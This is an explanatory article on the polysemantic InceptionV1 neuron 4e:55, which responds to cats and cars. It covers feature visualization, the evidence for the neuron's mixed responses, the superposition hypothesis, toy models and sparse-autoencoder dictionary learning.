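# InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron

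## The neuron and the evidence for its mixed responses

Neuron 4e:55 is one of several thousand in InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies photographs. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, and 4e:55 became their standard example after it appeared in the online journal Distill in 2017 and again in 2020. Explaining a network neuron by neuron requires most neurons to have one meaning, but 4e:55 seems to have at least two.

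### InceptionV1 and the label 4e:55

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network was an entry to that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers with learned weights, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same detector at every position of the image. Such a detector is called a channel, a unit or, a little loosely, a neuron. Its output at one position, the activation, is a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, with negative results set to zero.

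In the label "4e:55", "4e" is the layer mixed4e and "55" is the channel number. OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online catalogue of neurons in vision models, uses the same notation. Researchers use it partly because five versions of InceptionV1 are in circulation, so a verbal description can leave it unclear which neuron they mean.

Layer mixed4e has 832 channels, each of which produces a 14-by-14 grid of activations per image. The layer consists of four parallel branches that process the same input with windows of different sizes. Szegedy and colleagues list 256 channels from 1×1 convolutions, 320 from 3×3, 128 from 5×5, and 128 from a branch that first takes local maxima (pooling). The network then joins the four sets of channels in sequence. If the 1×1 branch comes first, channel 55 belongs to it.

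A GoogLeNet definition file from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, puts the 1×1 branch first, but it belongs to a separate implementation. The version that the Distill authors used can be checked indirectly. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related channels of the earlier layer mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, and a well-studied curve detector in that layer is number 379. If the 128 channels from the 1×1 branch and the 192 from the 3×3 branch come before it, the 5×5 branch covers numbers 320 to 415, which include 379. No other position for the 5×5 branch works. The 1×1 branch very likely comes first, but this isn't certain because swapping the first two branches would give the same range.

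If 4e:55 is a 1×1 channel, it takes its input from a single position in the previous layer. Its activation is then a weighted sum of the 528 channels of mixed4d at that position, with negative values set to zero. Whatever distinguishes a cat's face or a car's front must then already be present in those 528 numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "cat face". A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The 832 activations at one position define a point in a space with 832 axes, one per neuron, and any direction that doesn't lie along an axis mixes several neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions, and that these directions are often, though not always, individual neurons.

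### How feature visualization works

The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most, which are called its dataset examples. Feature visualization instead creates an image from scratch to activate the neuron.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise, run it through the network, and compute how a small change in each pixel's colour would alter the chosen channel's activation. They change the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat the process, 2,560 times for most of their pictures. On its own, this procedure produces fine-grained static that excites the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognizable. So at each step they also shift, rescale and rotate the image slightly, which favours patterns that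 still activate the neuron after these changes. They also adjust the image's spatial frequencies rather than its individual pixels, which reduces the static.

This kind of climb ends on one peak. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and the climb from the starting noise happens to lead towards cats, the finished image shows a cat and no sign of the cars. Starting again from fresh noise may not help. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) cite an earlier finding that different random starts usually end in the same picture. They instead sorted the real images that excite a neuron into clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started an optimization from each blurry average.

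*Feature Visualization* has a simpler remedy, the diversity term. The authors optimize several images at once and reward them for being different from each other. To measure difference they borrow a tool from artistic style transfer, the Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

Here aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). An entry is large when the two channels fire strongly in the same places. Written out as one long list of numbers, the matrix of image m becomes a vector gₘ, and the diversity term is the negative cosine similarity of these vectors, added up over all pairs:

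C = − Σ gₘ · gₙ / (‖gₘ‖ ‖gₙ‖), summed over all m ≠ n

The cosine is 1 when two images excite the same combinations of channels in the same proportions, and it falls towards 0 as the combinations diverge. Because of the minus sign, C rises as the images become less alike, and the optimizer maximizes C together with the neuron's activation. The Gram matrix sums over positions, which discards most of the information about where things are, so moving the same cat to another corner raises C far less than showing a different kind of thing.

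The diversity term can correct a misleading impression of what a unit responds to, as with unit 143 of layer mixed4a. The plain optimized image for this unit looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes, but they all share fur texture. The photographs are also consistent with a response to fur texture, and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

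### Cats, foxes, legs and cars

The 2017 article presents neuron 4e:55 as a harder case. The caption to the neuron's diverse images lists cats, foxes and cars, while the text above them lists car bodies and two types of animal faces. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues instead listed cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. They did not comment on the loss of the foxes or the addition of the legs. Other accounts differ depending on which article their writers had read. AISafety.info's introductory piece *what are polysemantic neurons* mentions the legs, while the philosophical paper *Semantics and explanation* (2020) mentions the foxes.

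Either way, the stimuli fall into two groups, animals and cars. Cat faces resemble fox faces, and cat legs belong to the same animal as cat faces, so a neuron for small furry animals would not be surprising. 4e:55 is puzzling because it also responds to cars.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that cats and cars look alike to the network in some way that people overlook. They point to the optimized images, which contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Everything in these images is there because it raised the neuron's activation. If the neuron really detected two bright round spots above a horizontal bar, a pattern that headlights and a bumper match about as well as eyes and a mouth do, there would be little reason for whiskers or fur to appear.

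This argument is decent but has a gap. Whiskers might appear because the mixed4d channels that supply the "two round spots" happen to fire best when whiskers surround them. The diversity term also rewards differences between the images, so it could make one shared layout appear in several forms. The legs are harder to explain this way, since a cat's leg has nothing like a pair of headlights. But none of this rules out a less obvious common property, such as some kind of sheen or contour.

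Other neurons in the same layer, mixed4e, lend the objection some support. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, many of them react to multiple concepts, but the concepts usually still look alike. For example, one neuron fires for satellite dishes and sombreros, and another for turtle shells and fretted instruments. Based on these neurons, one would have guessed that 4e:55 had a visual explanation too.

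An older case shows how such a guess can be followed up. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, credits Nguyen and colleagues with the earliest mention of polysemanticity its authors could find. Nguyen and colleagues had found a neuron in a variant of AlexNet, another image classifier, whose optimized image resembled both a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 photographs also included whales and sharks, which suggested "something underwater", but its top 1,000 included bells, human faces and trucks. They then used a method that marks which parts of a photograph drive a neuron's activation. In the turtles, the bell, the heads and the car wheels, the marked parts included a circular pattern rather like goggles. The list of objects had not suggested this shared shape, but they still thought the neuron might be a true amalgam. Neither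 Distill article reports a comparable analysis of the car photographs for 4e:55.

AISafety.info describes another test. If the neuron detected "sleekness", other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also excite it. The article says researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars, but it cites none, and the two Distill articles contain no such experiment. *Semantics and explanation* finds no apparent visual, contextual or categorical similarity between the cats and the cars, a judgement based on looking at the pictures. It is therefore more plausible that 4e:55 does not detect a feature shared by cats and cars, but this is still an inference.

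### How the evidence compares with that for curve detectors

*Zoom In* itself offers a standard to hold this against. For the curve detectors of mixed3b, Olah and colleagues list seven arguments:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
2. The photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Synthetic drawings of curves excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
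4. When the researchers rotate a photograph, one detector falls silent and the detector for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights leading into the neurons spell out a way of detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following their understanding of the algorithm, behave much like the originals.

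For 4e:55 the two articles report the first two. There are no synthetic cats or cars, no tuning experiment, no reading of the weights on either side of the neuron, and no hand-built copy. Joint tuning would be an odd thing to ask for, as it suits a family of neurons that detect rotated versions of one thing. The fifth argument is the one whose absence hurts. If one group of mixed4d channels with cat parts and another with car parts both fed the neuron through strong positive weights, that would be direct evidence of two separate causes, and on the 1×1 reading there are only 528 weights to inspect. (The essay does trace weights for a car detector elsewhere in the network, which is where its hypothesis of superposition comes from.)

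In its discussion of a dog-head detector, "Zoom In" calls the first two arguments together "quite a strong argument." Visualization establishes that a stimulus causes the neuron to fire, and photographs show whether it does so in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus exists. This evidence is enough to support the claim that cats and cars both excite 4e:55, but it doesn't establish how much of the neuron's activity each accounts for. For the curve detector 3b:379, the same group later labelled over 800 images by hand, sampled across the whole range of activation. Neither article reports such a count for the cat-and-car neuron.

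### Doubts about the method

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that the diversity term, by pushing the optimized images to differ, can make unrelated artifacts appear, "such as eyes". This could cast doubt on the images as evidence that the neuron responds to cat faces. However, the article also shows dataset examples next to the optimized images, and the diversity term doesn't affect which photographs excite a neuron.

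A photograph of a car also contains road, sky and reflections, and the neuron may be responding to any of them. The photographs that excite the neuron most also show little about what excites it moderately. Optimization addresses the first problem because it separates what causes the response from what tends to accompany it. It doesn't address the second, because it also produces images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible.

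Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) later made a more general attack on feature visualization in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built a circuit into InceptionV1 that made every unit of the last layer display the wrong visualization, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Nobody had tampered with the network in the Distill articles, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested the normal network. They compared the activations that a class's visualization causes in each layer with those that photographs of the class cause. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization's activations resembled those for photographs of its own class about as little as they resembled those for photographs of other classes. Similarity rose only in the last third.

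Their test concerned last-layer units, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a neuron in mixed4e. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found the visualizations for layers mixed4a to mixed4e abstract and hard to interpret, though more often than not consistent with dataset examples. This was an impression, not a measurement. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as dataset samples, though they warn that a model's owner can manipulate those as well.

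Their mathematical result is more directly relevant to 4e:55. They prove that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum reveals almost nothing about its values elsewhere, unless a great deal is already known about the function. Optimized images of cats and cars can therefore show that both excite the neuron, but they can't rule out a third thing that excites it or a common cause of both responses.

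### Several cases of one thing, or several things

Many neurons respond to pictures that look quite different without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head detector that works for any pose. Over three layers, the network keeps separate, mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons then respond to both. Olah and colleagues call a neuron that responds to several cases multifaceted, and treat polysemantic neurons as the multifaceted neurons whose cases are unrelated. As far as anyone has shown, a cat's face and a car's front are not two views of one object, as left-facing and right-facing dog heads are.

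Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on the observer. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) separates polysemantic units, which respond to pairs like mountains and highways, from a middle category of units whose stimuli are related only by appearance, such as fences and horizontal lines. The satellite dishes and sombreros would belong in the middle category, and so would 4e:55 if someone found a contour shared by cats and cars.

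The distinction matters to anyone trying to interpret a network's weights. A circuit, in the sense of *Zoom In*, is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. If a wheel detector has a strong positive weight to a car detector, wheels count as evidence for cars. But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between features, and nobody can consider these one at a time. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later cat detector would also pass on evidence of cars, and the reader would have to search the other weights for whatever cancels it. Olah and colleagues call polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme. They hoped either to "unfold" a network into one with pure features or to train networks without mixed neurons.

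### Neurons as the wrong unit

The 2017 article concluded from 4e:55 and similar examples that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. If a neuron is only one axis of the space of activations, another direction in that space might correspond to "cat face" alone.

Evidence on whether single neurons are more interpretable than random directions was limited and conflicting. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seem just as meaningful as single neurons. In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's own experience fell between these two results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but at a lower rate than neurons. They hand-picked the examples they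 published.

Neither result is strong evidence about well-chosen directions. A random direction mixes hundreds of neurons in arbitrary proportions, so random sampling is unlikely to find the specific mixture that represents cats, if one exists. The authors admitted that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones existed.

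## A car detector spread over dog neurons: the superposition hypothesis

In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues described a feature that lay along a direction, three years after some of them had admitted that they could not pick out meaningful directions. They traced the feature "car" from a single neuron into a group of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and proposed it as the reason polysemantic neurons form. Their example of a polysemantic neuron was 4e:55, which is not part of this circuit.

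### The car circuit

The car neuron is in mixed4c, two layers before mixed4e. It fires when neurons in the previous layer detect wheels at the bottom of the patch it covers and windows at the top. Information about cars has to pass through the next layer, mixed4d, to reach the end of the network. In mixed4d, the car feature spreads over a number of neurons that seem to be mostly dog detectors, rather than getting a neuron of its own. InceptionV1 has many dog detectors because it must tell about a hundred kinds of dog apart.

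Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, but the network mixes cars with dogs after it has already detected cars separately, since mixed4c has a neuron for cars alone. A failure to separate the two earlier, which could happen if the same intermediate shapes fed both detectors, therefore can't fully explain the mixing.

*Zoom In* suggests that spreading the car detector over dog neurons saves channels. A pure car neuron in mixed4d would use one of that layer's 528 channels, whereas neurons that already detect dogs can also represent cars. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still detect which one is present.

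The order of the layers is good evidence that the network can tell cars from dogs before it mixes them, but weaker evidence that it mixes them to save neurons. The essay reports no test of whether later layers recover the car from the dog neurons, and training could have produced the same weights by accident.

The essay doesn't trace the weights of 4e:55, but mixed4d feeds mixed4e. If mixed4d carries "car" mostly on dog neurons, 4e:55 probably gets its car signal from them. Its incoming weights would then include positive weights from apparent dog detectors and other weights that cancel the dog signal. These would be harder to interpret than weights from separate groups of cat and car neurons.

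### Three features in two neurons

The following illustration uses invented weights to show how a later layer could recover mixed features. Two neurons, A and B, hold three features. A cat produces the activations (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). The next layer reads them with three neurons of its own, where ReLU means "set negative results to zero":

| Image contains | A | B | Cat: ReLU(A−B) | Dog: ReLU(B−A) | Car: ReLU(A+B−1) |
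|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a cat and a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron A fires for cats and cars, so someone who looked only at A would describe it much as researchers describe 4e:55. Neuron B resembles the dog-and-car neurons of mixed4d. Both neurons respond to more than one feature, but the next layer recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone.

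The scheme fails in the last row. A cat and a dog together give (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the same as a car, so the next layer detects a car. A better readout wouldn't help, because the activations are identical in both cases.

How much this matters depends on how often cats and dogs appear together. Suppose each of the three features occurs in 1% of images, independently of the others. A cat and a dog then appear together without a car in about one in 10,000 images, while a car appears in one in 100, so about 1% of the car readings are false. If each feature occurred in half of all images, 20% would be false. Rarity matters so much to the superposition hypothesis because rare features seldom occur together and can therefore share neurons with few false readings.

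The example can also fail when a feature is weak, however rare the features are. A car at half strength gives (0.5, 0.5), and the car readout falls to zero. A real network has to handle features of varying strength, which is easier when it can spread each feature over many neurons.

### The geometry of superposition

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, meaning that their inner product is nonzero, and a single readout must recover every feature to within a chosen error. In the example above, the car direction lies at 45° to both the cat and the dog directions, and the readout works as long as the features are rare.

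A layer with m neurons has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of them must overlap. With two neurons the overlap is severe. With hundreds it can be slight, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The survey gives a lower limit on the worst overlap, the Welch bound. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an inner product of size

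√[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))]

or more. For ten times as many features as neurons in a layer the size of mixed4e (m = 832, d = 8,320), this comes to about 0.033, or an angle of roughly 88°. The bound doesn't guarantee that such an arrangement exists, and a layer like mixed4e has less room than this suggests, since its activations can't be negative. But it shows that a large number of features doesn't by itself force any two of them to overlap much.

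### Does training produce superposition?

The arithmetic shows only that superposition is possible. To test whether networks learn it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

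x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference from the others. When feature i is absent, the ReLU removes any negative interference, and a slightly negative bias bᵢ removes small positive interference too. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

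L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Feature j causes harmful interference only when it is present. As S approaches 1, almost every nonzero input contains only one feature, so inputs with several features contribute little to the loss. Without the final ReLU, representing extra features never lowers the loss, and the network keeps only the m most important ones however sparse the data are.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, the network represented four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon.

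The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues call it a phase change. The reason can be seen in a network with one dimension for two features, which can either store one and drop the other or store them as +1 and −1. Shi and colleagues work out the expected error for the simpler case of features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The error is p if the network drops a feature and 2p² if it stores both, because it then gets both wrong when they occur together. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005. They are equal at p = 0.5, where the better solution switches from one set of weights to a quite different one. In the trained networks, the switching point also depended on how important the second feature was.

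### When toy neurons are mixed and when they are pure

This first model can't be used to study mixed *neurons*. Rotating its m hidden numbers and adjusting the weights to match gives the same outputs, so no single hidden number has a special status. The model also relies on opposite directions, which need negative activations. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes it more like a layer of InceptionV1.

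With ten features and five neurons, the neurons were pure at low sparsity and mixed at high sparsity, and at intermediate sparsity the same network had both kinds. But the hidden ReLU wasn't useful for this task, and the networks tended to bypass it. So Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU. With pure neurons, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. They used 100 features and 40 neurons, so at most 20 features could have pure neurons.

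Elhage and colleagues found only pure neurons when each feature was present in at least 30% of inputs. At 10% a few neurons were slightly mixed, at 3% a small number were highly mixed, and at 0.1% all were highly mixed. In the intermediate range, the most important features tended to have their own neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) analysed a slightly different toy model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and reached a similar result. They found that the best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions, makes less important ones share, and ignores the least important. They also found that the amount of mixing depends on the architecture.

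Which features share a neuron also depends on which ones occur together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, training tended to put features that occurred together at right angles and let features that never occurred together interfere. If space ran out, features that occurred together sometimes merged into one. In 4e:55, cat faces and cat legs may therefore be parts of a merged "cat" feature, and cars may share the neuron because they rarely appear with cats. This is only a guess, since nobody has measured how these features are arranged in mixed4e.

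### From toy models to InceptionV1

*Toy Models of Superposition* uses "cat" and "car" as its example of two genuine features and treats "cat+car" as a mixture of features, though it doesn't analyse 4e:55. Under one of its working definitions, a feature is something that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. By that definition, a wide enough version of InceptionV1 should have separate neurons for cats and cars.

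Elhage and colleagues cite InceptionV1 as evidence that the toy models resemble real networks, because a larger share of its neurons are polysemantic in later layers. Those layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. Specific things are rarer, and this greater sparsity should produce more mixing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found the same trend in another image network, where channels in the fourth block of layers scored significantly higher on a measure of mixing than those in the third.

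This fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides how rare their features are, and neither comparison isolates rarity.

The deeper limitation is that researchers know a toy model's features only because they invented them. Nobody has a complete list of InceptionV1's features, so nobody can tell whether mixed4e represents more than 832. The toy features are also mostly independent and equally sparse, and the toy networks reconstruct their inputs or compute a simple function of them, while InceptionV1 classifies photographs. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition itself to carry over, along with the coexistence of pure and mixed neurons, but are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results,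 so the findings about toy models are solid, but they show only that superposition could produce a neuron like 4e:55.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and notes that mixed neurons do not by themselves show that superposition caused them. There are at least three alternative explanations in which a network has no need to fit in extra features.

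In the simplest case, the layer has fewer features than neurons, but the features don't line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on two neurons. Rotating the features' directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

The strict form of this can't explain 4e:55. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so two patterns of activations can be perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. If cats and cars each produce their own pattern in mixed4e, and 4e:55 is active in both, the patterns overlap. A looser form is still possible, in which the directions overlap but are few enough for a linear readout to separate them exactly. It predicts that a linear readout could recover "cat" from mixed4e without interference, however many other features were present.

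A mixed neuron could also be a step in a calculation. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. A neuron that computes x+y for this purpose fires when either is large, so it looks polysemantic even though the calculation requires the sum. If 4e:55 were such a neuron, later neurons would use the sum of cat and car directly, whereas under superposition they would use other neurons to tell the two apart. An image classifier has no obvious reason to need that sum.

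The second alternative is that features aren't fixed directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* develops a version of this idea. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the on-off patterns divide the space of activations into regions called polytopes. Within each region, the rest of the network is a linear function plus a constant, and this function may differ between regions. A direction with mixed meanings can then pass through several regions that each have a single meaning.

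The paper's own example of a mixed neuron is number 233 in layer inception5a of a PyTorch version of the network, which differs from the original. The neuron responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. The paper reports that clusters of nearby activations mostly had one meaning, and that region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. A third prediction, that boundaries would mark where scaling an activation up or down changes its meaning, held only in part.

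The polytope view predicts that, for 4e:55, cat images and car images fall into separate regions of mixed4e's activation space. Superposition predicts much the same, since a later layer has to distinguish them, so finding the two groups would not show which explanation is right. A better test would be to scale the activations for a cat and check whether the "cat" direction keeps its meaning. The paper also reports directions that seem to have one meaning throughout, which suggests that the two views are compatible.

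The third alternative is that the network has no features. It could in principle memorize images through arbitrary codes, like entries in a lookup table, and a neuron would then fire for whichever images happened to share part of a code. If so, the photographs that excite 4e:55 should be a haphazard collection. They fall into recognizable groups instead, which is evidence against this alternative.

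### Mixing by chance

Neurons might also become mixed by accident during training. *What Causes Polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The weights are random before training, so each feature happens to match one neuron slightly better than the others, and training strengthens that match. If two features start out best matched to the same neuron, both may stay there.

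With n features and m neurons, the chance that a given pair of features collides in this way is 1/m, and there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. In the toy model, about half of the collisions last, which gives roughly n²/(4m) mixed neurons. For 256 features, that means 64 mixed neurons if there are 256 neurons, and still about four if there are 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the estimate.

The toy model doesn't fit 4e:55 neatly. Collisions last in the model when the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, but cats and cars both push 4e:55 up. When two features push the same way in the model, one eventually drives the other out of the neuron. The toy model's inputs also contain only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron does less harm than it would with real photographs. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives some independent support to the broader point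 about accidents of training. It describes toy networks that became about as pure as the best networks trained with an explicit penalty on activations, and reached a lower error, simply because their biases started out negative.

Retraining InceptionV1 from different random weights would help separate the explanations. If chance put cats and cars together, other copies of the network should have mixed neurons with other pairings. Some pairings should recur more often if superposition is the cause, because in the toy models, which features are combined depends strongly on which ones occur together. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different networks, but their essay reports no search for a second cat-and-car neuron.

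## How the example led into dictionary learning

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network. The first neuron they mentioned, at the start of the paper, was 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts and had first appeared in Distill six years earlier. Their experiments, at the AI company Anthropic, were on a small language model. They broke down its activations using dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them.

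### The retellings

Bricken and colleagues call the neuron "a classic example". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by *Zoom In* co-author Cammarata, calls it the most famous polysemantic neuron. It is probably famous in large part because it is easy to picture. Bricken and colleagues also had a mixed neuron of their own, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, but it seems unlikely to become as well known.

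Descriptions of the neuron became simpler over time. Foxes appeared in the 2017 description but not in the 2020 one. The 2023 paper also left out the cat legs, leaving only one kind of animal part and one kind of car part.

The blogger Scott Alexander introduced the neuron to general readers a month after the paper came out, in the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. He correctly includes legs among the things the neuron responds to. He introduces it by saying that nothing in the middle of a network represents "dog", but InceptionV1 is a poor example of this because its middle layers contain many dog detectors. The Anthropic team also graded 412 ranges of activation from 162 neurons and features, not 412 neurons and features as he writes.

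The "sleekness" test, which neither Distill article reports, may also be a product of retelling. AISafety.info describes it as generating many images that excite the neuron and checking whether snakes and ferrets appear among them. That is close to feature visualization with the diversity term, which the 2017 article applied to 4e:55. An older version of the AISafety.info article, which seems to be a draft, credits "feature visualizations with diversity" directly. The "experiments" on "neurons like this one" may therefore be the Distill pictures. If so, AISafety.info's statement that such neurons activate only on cats and cars is too strong, because optimized images can't rule out that the neurons respond to something else, and the 2017 caption included foxes.

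### From overlapping directions to a dictionary

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer's activations are sums of feature directions that overlap, with few features active at once. Bricken and colleagues write this as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation vector, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. For a single neuron, such as number 55, this becomes

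x₅₅ ≈ b₅₅ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,₅₅

A neuron is then polysemantic when several unrelated features have large entries for it. If mixed4e has a "cat face" direction and a "car front" direction, both have a positive 55th entry, and the other 831 entries distinguish them.

Nobody knows the directions in advance. Even with known directions, 832 neurons and 8,000 features give more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many combinations of feature activations produce the same x. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because few of those combinations use only a handful of features. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

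A sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximation. It is a small network that guesses the feature activations in one step,

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

and then rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. Training adjusts the directions, the weights Wₑ and the offsets b and bₑ to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. A count of active features would measure sparsity more directly, but it changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The directions must have length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise halve the penalty without becoming any sparser, by doubling every direction and halving every activation.

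Bricken and colleagues also tried more powerful methods of dictionary learning, but settled on the autoencoder partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An autoencoder is less likely to do this because its encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the network.

### What the penalty does with a cat and a dog

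Scaled to length 1, the cat, dog and car directions of the two-neuron example are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2).

Suppose the activation is (1, 1). The dictionary can reconstruct it exactly either as a car with activation √2, for an L1 penalty of about 1.41, or as a cat plus a dog, each with activation 1, for a penalty of 2. Both reconstructions have zero error, so "car" has the lower total loss, even when the image contained a cat and a dog. This mistake stays uncommon as long as the features are rare.

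The same thing happens when the cat and dog differ in strength. A clear cat with a fainter dog gives the vector (1, 0.5), and explaining it as a cat and a dog has a penalty of 1.5. A cat at strength 0.5 plus a car at strength 0.71 gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.21. The penalty is therefore lower for an explanation that includes a car, although there is none in the image.

The penalty is also the only reason the dictionary would contain a car direction, because the two neurons alone already reconstruct every activation perfectly. Adding a car direction reduces the L1 penalty by 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 each time a car appears. If there were no cars but cats and dogs often appeared together, the same direction would reduce the penalty by just as much each time they did. So a dictionary can learn a feature for a frequent combination of two things that the network represents separately.

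One of the larger dictionaries trained by Bricken and colleagues has over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. Having one feature for "the" and another for physics would require fewer features, and they say the L1 penalty may be pushing too far towards sparsity. But they suspect that the language model does represent some of these combinations, because doing so lets it make more specific predictions about the next word.

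### The 2023 experiment

The language model was a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, with one layer and 512 neurons. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. After training it on 100 billion tokens, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion data points from its neurons' activations. The resulting dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

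One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that behaves most like it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature is a direction with a single meaning that no neuron has, a kind of result that was only a hope in the 2017 article.

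The authors chose that feature because it was easy to check. To judge typical features, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each one up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could form no hypothesis.

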